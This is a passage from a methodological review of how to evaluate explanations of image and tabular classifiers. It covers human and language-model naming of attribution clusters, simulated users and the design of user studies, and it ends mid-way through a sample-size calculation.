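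The students' kappa was 0.288. They answered yes about 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65% of pairs. A kappa of 0.288 corresponds to actual agreement of about 75%, which is less than a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

Averages over many judgements were much more consistent. The students accepted 91.4% of the prototypes from ProtoSSL, which first learns its prototypes without diagnoses, and 66.4% of those from a model trained directly on the diagnoses. All seven students accepted a larger share of ProtoSSL's prototypes. A small panel can therefore compare two sets of prototypes fairly well, even though one person's judgement of one prototype is unreliable.

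Whether people accept a pattern is also a poor guide to whether it helps a model classify. The model with the less popular prototypes performed slightly better on the full test set, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.900 against 0.881. Song and colleagues suggest that training on the diagnoses may favour patterns that separate the classes well but look less typical to a person. An auditor who accepted only groups that look like textbook examples would reject such patterns first.

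The students also had an easier task than someone naming a strategy cluster. They knew the diagnosis and only had to answer yes or no, whereas a person naming a cluster can choose any words. Agreement on names could well be lower.

### Names written by language models

A display with hundreds of clusters needs more names than people can easily write, so developers increasingly use language models to write them. Most available tests of such names used clusters of texts or of a language model's internal activations, rather than clusters of attributions. These tests show which ways of checking a name are feasible, but their success rates do not transfer directly to strategy clusters.

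*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared human and model names in a blind test. Nine annotators first wrote 303 names for concepts inside a language model, using lists of words associated with each concept. Eight annotators then rated five candidate names per concept from 1 to 5: one written by the language model, two written by other people, and two distractors that belonged to similar concepts. The order was random, and nobody rated a name they had written. The language model's names were rated higher than the distractors and at least as high as the human names.

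The design is careful, although it covers only 34 concepts. Its main limitation is that the raters judged each name against the same word lists the human namers had used, so a name could summarise its list perfectly and still misdescribe what the concept does in the model.

A quiz is another way to test names. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) showed annotators the prominent journals and papers in a cluster and asked them to pick its label from four options, three of which came from random clusters in the same dataset. On 50 botany clusters, two annotators chose the same label for 38 (76%). If choices were spread evenly across the four options, chance agreement would be about 25%, which puts kappa near 0.68.

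The higher agreement is probably partly due to the easier task, and two annotators can agree on a wrong label. The annotators were also the paper's authors. Random distractors make the quiz easier still, because someone might choose "Plant genetics" over three unrelated labels even if it fits the neighbouring cluster just as well. For strategy clusters, the distractors should be the names of the nearest clusters in the same class.

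*CLUE* (2026) groups sentences by the events they describe. An annotator then rates each group's name as correct, wrong or novel (not on the standard list of event types). The annotator sees the true label, which could influence the rating, and the five sentences closest to the centre of the cluster, which don't show what the sentences near its edge are like. A more basic problem with testing names for strategy clusters is that there is usually no list of true strategies to compare them with.

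*Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) avoids the need for true labels by defining a name's accuracy as how well someone given only the name can identify the items it refers to. In the loan example, "rejected applicants" fits all six applicants, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Six names that each describe one applicant would be perfectly accurate, but nobody would learn anything general from them. The best names lie between these extremes.

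### When the prompt shapes the name

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a similar recovery test in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They clustered sentences from language models' written reasoning by the models' internal activations, and had the model o4-mini write a title and description for each cluster. A second model received the title and description, along with sentences from inside and outside the cluster, and had to decide which sentences belonged to it.

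They scored the answers with F1, which combines recall and precision. Suppose someone receives 20 members and 20 non-members, and accepts 18 of the members and 12 of the non-members. Recall, the share of members accepted, is 18/20, or 0.90. Precision, the share of accepted items that are members, is 18/30, or 0.60. F1 is 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.72. An F1 score means little without a baseline, which here is the score for a name so vague that it fits everything. Someone using that name would accept all 40 items, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.67.

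The judging models also need checking. Venhoff and colleagues used three kinds of judgement to score their categories, and human and model judgements agreed only moderately on each, with a kappa or correlation of 0.45 to 0.52. Agreement was much higher on well-defined categories.

Venhoff and colleagues also asked one person to name 15 clusters without seeing o4-mini's titles. Eight names matched exactly, six matched partly and one disagreed. They count the exact and partial matches together as 14 of 15 in agreement and call this strong validation. But partly matching names can differ in substance. The person named one cluster "Calculate physical properties", while o4-mini named it "Applying Known Formulas". A sentence that applies the quadratic formula to a pure algebra problem fits only o4-mini's name.

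The person tended to name the topic, while o4-mini tended to name the type of reasoning, as expected from a prompt that asked it for the "precise cognitive function" of the sentences. The prompt also asked which sentences the category excludes, but all the example sentences came from inside the cluster, so any boundary o4-mini described was partly a guess.

Venhoff and colleagues also test the categories causally, by adding a vector for each category to another model's activations and measuring whether that model's reasoning improves. The vectors don't depend on the titles, so the results would be the same if every title were wrong. An intervention tests a category's title only if researchers use the title to decide what to change.

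The prompt's influence is easier to see in *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026). Lin and Huang used a language model to describe why a larger model had solved problems that a smaller one had failed, clustered the descriptions, and had GPT-5.2 write a tag for each cluster. In the prompt, they instructed GPT-5.2 to remove everything specific to a subject, for example by replacing "chemical valency" with "structural constraints". They also instructed it to start each tag with an action verb, and gave "Mapping", "Verifying", "Reducing", "Deriving" and "Resolving" as examples.

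Five of the 12 final tags begin with one of these verbs, and the paper's main finding is that larger models excel at "Constraint-Guided Reasoning". The tags are weak evidence for this finding because the prompt had already suggested the word. The finding may still be true, and Lin and Huang support it with a separate analysis of where the smaller models first go wrong.

GPT-5.2 then helped choose between alternative clusterings. It received the tags and definitions but not the clusters' members, so it could not judge whether a tag was true of its cluster. Its instructions reserved the highest interpretability score for tags that provide an "Aha!" moment. A fluent but false name could therefore score very well.

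### A procedure for naming strategy clusters

Before anyone sees the cluster, the analyst should set aside some of its members for testing. At least three people should then name the cluster separately, using the remaining members. They should see both the inputs and the attributions for a random selection of these members, including some at the edge of the cluster. They should also be free to answer that they see nothing in common, because people who are required to give a name will give one even if they see no pattern.

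A language model can also be used to name the group. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* reports that model names are highly consistent across repetitions, but similar answers from one model are not independent opinions. If the namers disagree, the analyst should keep all the names as rival hypotheses and use the tests to choose between them, because a discussion at this stage could easily end with everyone adopting the most confident person's name.

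The people naming a cluster should also see predictions from outside it, most usefully ones of the same class that look similar but have different attributions. For the hurdle cluster, these would be horse pictures that contain hurdles but belong to another cluster. If such pictures are common, "pictures with hurdles" is too broad a name. Johnson and colleagues note that most tools retrieve the examples most similar to those that support a user's hypothesis. They suggest retrieving examples that contradict it instead, which might counteract confirmation bias.

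The next step is to rewrite the name so that another person can apply it. In their instructions to participants, Johnson and colleagues reject "small tennis rackets", because nobody can say what counts as small, and suggest "tennis rackets designed for children". A strategy's name should also state what the model relies on and what would happen if that feature changed. For example, "Hurdles" could become "In these pictures, removing the wooden poles lowers the 'horse' score by at least 20%, and removing an equal area of background lowers it by less than 5%." The percentages are arbitrary, but the analyst has to choose them before the test, because otherwise almost any drop will look like confirmation.

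To test whether the name picks out the group, the analyst can then mix the members they set aside with similar non-members and ask someone who hasn't seen the cluster to pick out the members using only the name. If the person accepts many non-members, the name is too broad. If they reject many members, either the name is too narrow or the cluster contains more than one strategy. But a name can pass this test without describing the cause. "Young applicants" would pass if everyone in the postcode group happened to be under 25 and nobody else was.

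To find out whether the name describes the cause, the analyst has to edit the named feature, using the controls described in the previous section, or collect new data in which that feature varies independently of everything else. The analyst should test rival names the same way. If removing the poles has little effect but removing the arena sand has a large effect, the cluster may be real but misnamed.

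The analyst should break down the results by individual prediction as well as average them. Suppose that removing the poles lowers the score by 40% in half of the pictures and not at all in the other half. The average drop of 20% would meet the threshold, but the name would be false for half of the group. The group probably contains two strategies, so the analyst should split it, name the parts and test the new names on pictures that were not used in the first round.

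Some names will remain untested because the feature is hard to edit or too few new examples exist. Johnson and colleagues had to leave out almost a quarter of their hypotheses because they lacked matching pictures. The display should mark untested names as guesses, or number the clusters instead.

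## Which claims need human participants

A group's stability and faithfulness depend only on the model, the data and the software, but its usefulness also depends on the reader. The makers of SpRAy, PCX, SUBPLEX and StrategyAtlas collected very different evidence about their tools:

| Tool | Main evidence | Who read the output | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Example clusters, and edits to pictures | The researchers | The model uses some of the features that the clusters show |
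| PCX | Example prototypes, and automatic scores for faithfulness, stability, sparseness, coverage and outlier detection | The researchers | The prototypes have certain measurable properties and can reveal faults in the data |
| SUBPLEX | Three worked examples, and one-hour interviews | The project's own experts, and five other data scientists | Data scientists can form hypotheses with the display |
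| StrategyAtlas | Use in an insurer's project to accept applications automatically | The insurer's data scientists | Professionals can use it while improving a real model |

Chan and colleagues interviewed five data scientists with between three months and five years of experience building models. After an introduction to SUBPLEX and the credit data, the participants explored the display and told the interviewer what they made of it. All five paid close attention to the projection, although most distrusted its layout because they knew how such methods work. They found inspecting every feature instead too laborious. Evidently, people can know that a projection may mislead them and still rely on it.

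The participants also noticed that scrambled features had surprisingly high attributions in one or two groups. They suspected that the model was overfitted, that information had leaked into the training data, or that the attribution method was at fault. These hypotheses are sensible, but the interviews did not establish whether any was true. Chan and colleagues conclude that SUBPLEX encourages "more ingenious ideas", but showing this would require a comparison group that worked without the tool. They acknowledge that they wanted a range of impressions and did not try to measure how well people perform tasks.

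Collaris and van Wijk report that professional data scientists used StrategyAtlas to understand a complex model and improve the version in production, which is closer to real use than an interview. But neither their summary of the project nor a later one by Collaris and colleagues gives the number of data scientists or compares StrategyAtlas with other ways of working. The model might have improved simply because experts spent time examining it. The same research group tested a simpler display, which plots a feature's contribution against its value, in an online survey of 22 machine learning professionals and visualization experts. They report that participants gave more correct answers, felt more confident and reached insights faster than with earlier techniques. Such a comparison can support the claim that a display helps people.

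### How often researchers test explanations with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large publication database with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned some form of human testing in the title or abstract. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested their method with people. Some of the other 109 called their method explainable by design, while others only compared its output with labels that people had written.

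The true share is almost certainly higher. The search matched "human", "user" or a similar word just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not before "study", so it missed abstracts that mention only a "user study". It would also classify StrategyAtlas as a paper without human testing, because the abstract describes the data scientists' work in other words.

Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only from 0.7% to 7%. But they also cite a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, who examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five of those papers reported tests with users, nearly 30 times the 0.7% share, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. The two samples differ, so neither figure is a precise estimate for the whole field, but both suggest that most researchers do not test their explanations with people.

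Suh and colleagues also found weaknesses in the 128 human tests. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, and several had only two or three experts. Many recruited students to test methods intended for specialists such as doctors or pilots. Some researchers only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad one. The presence of a user study is therefore weak evidence that a method helps anyone.

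### The case for relying less on human judgement

Dreyer and colleagues object that many explanation methods depend on repeated human assessment, which is laborious and may be biased. They want PCX to reduce this dependence. PCX can approve predictions that lie close to a prototype and flag unusual ones. Automatic scores also allow comparisons across many attribution methods, networks and layers, which would be too much work for human judges.

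*Where Does My Model Underperform?* takes the opposing view. It notes that developers of slice discovery tools had rarely checked whether people could understand the output. It also warns against judging a tool by how many pictures in a slice fit one description, because the model may not do badly on every picture that fits. A convenient measure can therefore seem like a reasonable substitute for usefulness if nobody checks what people conclude from the output.

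The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because using fewer human judgements to check a model is different from evaluating a tool without people. If PCX flags unusual predictions by a fixed rule, researchers can test the rule without participants, using predictions they already know to be good or bad. But Dreyer and colleagues also call PCX "an intuitive and explainable tool for model validation". Whether a tool is intuitive depends on its users, and none of the five scores measures that.

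Human bias is a good reason to remove human judgement from a process where possible, and to measure how people read the display where they still have to. Suh and colleagues add that the datasets researchers use to measure accuracy also contain human biases, yet nobody stops measuring accuracy for that reason.

### Finding faults, auditing and making decisions

The argument for automatic evaluation is strongest when a developer is looking for faults. With PCX, Dreyer and colleagues found a prototype of tigers in the ImageNet class "tiger cat" and one of buses in "passenger car". Anyone can see from the pictures that the labels are wrong. If a prototype instead suggests a shortcut, as when its dogs appear with tennis balls, the developer can edit the pictures and check whether the prediction changes. A biased reading of the prototype does little harm here, because testing the edited pictures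 will show that a false hypothesis is wrong.

Researchers need a user study if they claim that a tool helps developers find more faults, or find them sooner, but not if they claim only to have used the tool to find a particular fault. The people who built the tool can't stand in for its users, because they know its quirks and can choose which successes to report. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that even domain experts who helped create an explanation method can greatly overestimate how well they understand it.

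An auditor of the loan model might need to know whether it relies on the applicant's postcode. Software can change the postcode, keep everything else the same, and count how many decisions change. Two auditors would get the same number, which is an advantage over asking each to interpret a map. But the test covers only features that somebody thought to test. The main reason to give an auditor a strategy display is to reveal unexpected features, and whether it does so depends on what the auditor notices.

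An auditor who overlooks a small group may clear a faulty model, and stability and faithfulness scores would not reveal the mistake. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to show auditors some models with known faults and some without, and count the wrong verdicts. If the software gives the verdict itself, they can run the same test without auditors.

The automatic scores are least adequate when someone uses an explanation to make a decision. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, describe a study that Amarasinghe and colleagues ran with professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed online purchases, with 112 features each, and decided which were fraudulent. For some purchases, they saw only the purchase and a fraud model's score. For others, they also saw the six features to which one of three methods gave the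 largest attributions. None of the methods improved on the score alone. A perfectly faithful attribution would show the analyst what the model relied on, but the analyst needs to know whether the purchase is fraudulent. Faithfulness still matters, because a convincing but false explanation could make decisions worse.

Some claims do not need a broad user study. Suh and colleagues accept that a scientist who uses explanations to discover a principle can present the principle itself, which other experts can check directly.

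### Simulated users

Because user studies are expensive, researchers usually compare only a few explanation methods, often the best-known ones. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose screening the candidates first with simulated users (SimEvals). A simulated user is a machine learning model that receives the same information as a participant, such as an input and its attributions. It learns from examples with correct answers, then answers the same kind of question about new examples. If an explanation doesn't improve the model's answers, it probably lacks the information a person would need.

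Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. In the first, called forward simulation, participants predicted the model's output on a new input. In the second, they said whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the third, they judged whether the model's training data contained a fault, in which the average age of 38 had replaced the real ages of 10% of the people with high incomes.

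For the second and third tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 online workers for each type of explanation. Besides SHAP, they tested LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Explanation | Effect of a feature: simulated | Effect of a feature: people | Faulty ages: simulated | Faulty ages: people |
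|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

The simulated users identified the explanations that helped people most, which were LIME for the effect of a feature, and SHAP and GAM for the faulty ages. But they performed much better than people did. With SHAP, simulated users detected the faulty ages every time, while people were wrong in about a third of cases. The simulation also didn't predict small differences. On the effect of a feature, simulated users did slightly better with SHAP than without an explanation, and people did slightly worse, though neither difference was reliable.

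Simulated users are also poorly suited to detecting explanations that mislead people. A positive SHAP value for a feature doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, but a person might easily assume it does. A simulated user doesn't start with that assumption, and if the attributions point the wrong way in its training examples, it can learn to ignore or reverse them.

In the example with the faulty ages, simulated users were right 63% of the time with SHAP values for one data point, 84% of the time with 10, and almost always with 100. This supports showing many attributions at once, but it does not show that clustering them helps.

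Martin and colleagues compared simulated users with the analysts in the fraud study. They measured performance by the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. The analysts lost 9.2% with the model's score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the three kinds of attribution. The simulated users lost 9.7% with the score alone and between 7.1% and 10.3% with attributions. The attributions did not make a statistically significant difference for either group, which Martin and colleagues count as agreement.

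This agreement is weak, because two small studies can both miss a real difference. The analysts did best without attributions, while the simulated users did better with two of the three kinds than with none. These differences may be due to chance. On individual purchases, the simulated users predicted the analysts' verdicts no better than the fraud model's own score did. Martin and colleagues stress that simulated users do not replace a user study.

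The software computes strategy clusters from the attributions, so the clusters give no new information to a simulated user that already has all the attributions. A test with such a user could therefore show no benefit even if the clusters helped people, who can't keep thousands of attributions in mind. Chen and colleagues leave the visual presentation of explanations out of their method, but presentation is most of what a strategy display adds. A fairer test with simulated users would compare summaries of similar length, such as four prototypes against a ranking of features by average importance.

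### Language models as participants and judges

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a 2022 survey of user studies, considered it unrealistic to replace people with simulations, partly because cognitive biases affect human decisions. Researchers have since tried language models as substitutes, which may reproduce some human habits because they learn from human writing. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one user study with seven language models in place of participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but agreement varied with the model and with settings such as memory.

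One study is a narrow basis for trusting this method, so *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends the comparison to five studies and 14 models that can process images. It tests whether the models rank several explanation methods in the same order as people do, rather than whether they reproduce an effect. Agreement on the ranking matters more to someone who has to choose between the methods.

*ConSim* (2025) comes closer to strategy displays, because it uses language models to predict a classifier's output from concept-based explanations. Some classifiers had 500 concepts, so the researchers removed the unimportant ones and sorted the rest into four levels of importance, which made the text short and easy for a language model to read. A test like this could help an analyst choose between cluster names, but it can't show whether a person would misread the gaps on a t-SNE map. *ConSim* presents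 such tests as an approximation that can justify paying for a study with people.

Other researchers ask a language model to rate explanations instead of using them. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-thinking-mini to rate other models' explanations of their image classifications on nine measures, each scored from 1 to 5. To check these scores, three researchers rated a sample of 192 explanations, with two researchers rating each. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the average human rating was above 0.60 on six of the nine measures, including 0.73 for how easy the explanation was to understand and 0.66 for whether it named features that distinguish the class from the alternatives.

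The judge did worse at checking facts. The correlation was 0.38 for whether every claim was visible in the picture and 0.23 for whether the explanation counted things correctly. The 0.38 may understate the judge's ability, because most explanations scored close to 5 on this measure and so differed little. The counting scores have a more serious problem, since a second judge model hardly agreed with the first (0.17). These results suggest that a language model can judge whether a cluster name is readable more reliably than whether it is true of the pictures.

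Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues do not report how well the human raters agreed, so it is unclear whether another person would have matched the average rating better than the judge did. Even a judge that matched it perfectly would replace only the ratings. In Song and colleagues' study, medical students preferred the ECG prototypes of the model that classified slightly less well. An analyst can use a language model to discard confusing names before a study, but must test the remaining names with people to learn whether they help anyone predict what the classifier will do.

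## Designing a study of strategy clusters

Researchers planning a study with participants first have to decide what they want to claim about readers. One testable claim is that people who studied the clusters predict the model's answers on new pictures more accurately than people who studied the same pictures in random groups. This claim names a task, a comparison and a measure, and a study could show it to be false, whereas "people understand the model better" is too vague to test.

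Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, as when doctors make diagnoses with the tool. In a human-grounded evaluation, participants, usually lay people, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as PCX's five scores, instead of participants. They recommend formal measures mainly for kinds of explanation that experiments with people have already validated. No such experiments have validated the kind of explanation produced by any of the four tools compared in the previous section.

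### Choosing the task

In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output on new inputs, whether or not that output is correct. This tests the claim that the display teaches people how the model generally behaves. Each prediction is quick, so one person can answer dozens of items. But people can often predict the output without knowing the reason for it. Someone who sees a horse with a copyright tag will predict "horse" whether or not they know that the model relies on the tag. The test therefore needs items on which different strategies would produce different outputs, such as a car with the tag.

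Counterfactual simulation tests more directly whether people know which features the model needs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), participants see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. In the loan example, they might predict whether applicant E would still be rejected with a different postcode. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people what they would change to get a desired output, but Hase and Bansal found predictions easier to collect in large numbers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) still uses Hase and Bansal's two definitions. The main difficulty is making realistic edits. Many of Hase and Bansal's edited film reviews contained phrases that no reviewer would write.

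Researchers who claim that a display reveals unexpected faults can plant a fault in a model and see whether participants find it. They need to check that the model learned the fault. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added an accidental feature to inputs the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how many the model reassigned to the class linked with the feature. They treated a model as faulty if it reassigned more than 85% and as sound if it reassigned fewer than 10%. Such a study also needs sound models, because otherwise a display that makes people suspect every model would look successful. At least some participants should not know what kind of fault to look for, as in the blinded part of the 2022 study.

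If the display is meant to help with release decisions, participants can choose between two models with similar test scores, one of which has a fault. Each pair yields only one answer per participant, and a guess is right half the time, so the study needs many participants or many pairs.

Repairing a model is the task closest to a developer's work. Participants might remove or relabel training data, and the researchers would then retrain the model and test it on data without the accidental feature. The result depends on the repair method as well as the display. Participants should write down what they think the fault is before they try to repair it. Otherwise the researchers can't tell people who missed the fault from people who found it but couldn't fix it.

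A good result in forward simulation, where people predict a model's output, does not show that a display helps auditors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People predicted a model's output better when they could see its workings and it had few features, but seeing the workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes.

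### Choosing the comparison conditions

A strategy display contains examples, model predictions, heatmaps and groups, and any of these could help. Each comparison condition removes or replaces one of them:

| What the comparison group sees | What a better result with strategy clusters rules out |
|---|---|
| Pictures and the model's predictions | That examples of the model's behaviour are enough |
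| The same pictures with heatmaps, ungrouped | That single explanations are enough |
| The same pictures and heatmaps in random groups | That any arrangement in groups is enough |
| The same pictures and heatmaps in groups of similar inputs | That sorting the pictures by appearance is enough |

Only the comparisons with random groups and groups of similar inputs can show whether grouping by strategy itself helps. If participants who see strategy clusters do better only than those who see ungrouped heatmaps, the reason could be that four short rows are easier to study than one long list.

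Random groups can also mislead people, who may see meaningless patterns in them. If strategy clusters beat random groups but not ungrouped heatmaps, their advantage may come only from the harm random groups do. The study therefore needs to compare strategy clusters with both random groups and ungrouped heatmaps.

Comparing strategy clusters with clusters of similar inputs also fails if the two methods produce nearly the same groups. For example, PCX's prototypes for brown, white and black hens might look much like clusters of the photographs themselves. Researchers should measure the overlap before the study and choose a model for which the groupings differ.

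All conditions should use the same pictures, because a real display would probably show prototypes, which might teach people more than randomly chosen pictures even without any groups. The main comparison should also leave out cluster names, because a good name could help people even if the grouping didn't. A separate comparison of the same clusters with and without names can test whether the names help.

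The closest precedent for such a study is *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023). The study's model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each explanation described a change that would have altered the prediction, such as working 62 hours a week instead of 40. In one condition, every person in the data got an individual explanation. In another, five similar people shared a target, such as 50 hours a week. In a third, participants also read that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

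All three conditions used the same people and closely matched explanations, so the study isolates the effect of sharing an explanation. But it had no random groups and no condition without explanations. The training items appeared in random order, which scattered the five members of each group among 40 items. Participants may never have noticed the groups, whereas a strategy display would show the members side by side.

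*Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) comes closer to the similar-inputs condition. Some participants saw a picture with its four nearest neighbours on a t-SNE map, while others saw only the picture. This design can't separate the effect of seeing similar pictures from the effect of seeing any four extra pictures.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, dealt with the same problem for single heatmaps. They included one condition without explanations and another with maps that showed the visually striking parts of each picture but contained no information about the classifier. If these maps had helped as much as real heatmaps, the benefit would have come from looking at the pictures more carefully. Random groups serve the same purpose in a study of clusters.

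### Participants and training

Lay participants are enough to test whether a display makes patterns easier to see, but a claim about developers or auditors should be tested with them. Participants who already know the subject of the pictures can answer from that knowledge without using the explanations. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) therefore used bird species that few participants could identify and hid the class names.

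Every participant needs a tutorial, practice items and a short comprehension test. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a study of how people read attributions, recruited 335 people and excluded another 165 who failed the comprehension questions. Such exclusions are reasonable if the test comes before random assignment to conditions, but a later test may exclude different kinds of people from each condition.

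Such losses were uneven in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), where 130 of the 196 participants who failed an attention check were in the condition without AI support. The researchers suspect that these people weren't used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions hidden in it. Those who remained were probably more careful than average, which could make the condition look better than it was. The researchers assigned the last 151 participants to particular conditions to fill the gaps, so the assignment was no longer fully random.

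Each participant should see only one condition, because someone who notices a strategy in one condition will still know about it in the next. In the slice study, *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, each student saw the output of all three methods, but for a different class of object each time. This design makes better use of a small sample, although practice with one method can still affect how people use the next.

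Hase and Bansal instead tested the same people before and after they saw explanations. Participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs on new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but Colin and colleagues criticise this order of conditions because the improvement could also come from studying the examples twice. A group that studies the examples twice without explanations would separate the two effects.

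Study time is harder to equalise. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants took 10.1 minutes on average in the baseline condition and 16.2 minutes with the most elaborate interface. If the second group had done better, the extra six minutes might have been the reason. Researchers can set a fixed time, but people using a complex display may then have too little. They can also leave the time open and report how long participants took. A fixed time is better for testing the grouping itself, while an open one is closer to real use.

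Researchers also disagree about how far to simplify a display. Kim and colleagues removed technical details that had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Colin and colleagues object that complexity is part of the burden a method places on its users, so a study that removes it compares methods unfairly. For strategy clusters, four rows of pictures may test the idea of grouping better than an interactive map with menus. But a good result with the rows would be weak evidence of how well people could use the full ViRelAy or SUBPLEX interface.

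### Unseen items, balanced predictions and leaks

The test items must be new to the participants, or the test may measure only memory. Near-duplicates, such as two photographs from the same series, should not appear in both training and test.

The test items should include as many wrong predictions as right ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who can recognise the objects can predict 90% of its answers without knowing anything about the model. Warren and colleagues tested participants only on people the model had classified correctly. Participants already predicted about 80% of the answers during training, which left little room for improvement. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so a participant who always gives the true label scores 50%. In their counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the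 model's prediction.

Researchers should report participants' scores separately for the model's right and wrong predictions, because a score on a balanced set of the two does not estimate performance in everyday use. Suppose participants anticipate 85% of the model's right predictions and 40% of its wrong ones. They would score 62.5% on the balanced set, but 80.5% in everyday use if the model is right 90% of the time.

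A leak occurs when an explanation gives away the answer participants are supposed to predict. In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, participants see an explanation of the test item itself, and many explanations make the answer trivial to predict. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people who saw attributions as coloured bars learned to add them up and choose the side with the larger total. Since attributions usually add up to the model's score, this method works well even if people learn nothing about the model.

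Strategy displays can reveal the model's answer in less obvious ways. SpRAy and PCX form groups within a class, so telling participants which group a test picture belongs to also tells them the model's answer. The picture's position on a map that covers several classes can also reveal it. Participants should see only the test picture, without a heatmap, group or position. Hase and Bansal, as well as Colin and colleagues, also showed explanations only in the training phase.

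Hiding the training material as well makes the test depend on memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned. Participants can keep the clusters of training pictures open during the test because the clusters contain no information about any particular test picture. An analyst would also use a display this way. Participants in the other conditions must have the same access to their own training material.

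Participants should answer every item. If they can skip the difficult ones, a display that explains only a few clear cases will look better than it is.

### Why ratings cannot replace performance

Asking people whether they like or trust a display is easier than measuring what they can do with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether such ratings predict performance. They showed people 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgement either with four meals it had identified as similar or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

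In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement from its explanation. This is a proxy task, because nobody would use such a system just to guess what it will say. In another experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation. The results were as follows, in percent:

| | Predicting the AI's judgement | Judging the meal themselves |
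|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62 | 37 |
| Trusted the AI that showed similar meals more | 58 | 35 |
| Correct when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40 | 63 |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41 | 48 |

People who judged the meals themselves preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. Their ratings were therefore a poor guide to which explanation helped them catch errors. The proxy task was misleading too, because people doing it preferred the similar meals and showed no difference in performance between the two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, while people making decisions can ignore them. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

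Forward simulation can still be useful. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants the test item's explanation and true fat content, and used no real model. They did not test people on unseen items without explanations, which would measure what people had learned about a model. Their results do show that a claim about better decisions needs a test in which people make those decisions.

Kim and colleagues also found that people rate explanations too generously. Their participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. They wanted a model to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would give up explanations. In Hase and Bansal's test with film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Ratings can still show whether people would be willing to use a display, so it makes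 sense to collect them after the performance test.

Thinking aloud can also change behaviour. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to judge the meals while talking through their reasoning, 8 preferred similar meals, as in the proxy task. These interviews help researchers find out why a display confuses people, but they should be separate from the main test.

### How many participants

Suppose that people predict 60% of the model's answers with random groups and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 70% with strategy clusters. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real. If all answers were independent, the number needed in each condition would be

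n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.70. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and the denominator is 0.01, so n is about 353.

Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person answers m items and the correlation between two answers from one person is ρ, the number of answers has to grow by the design effect:

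design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

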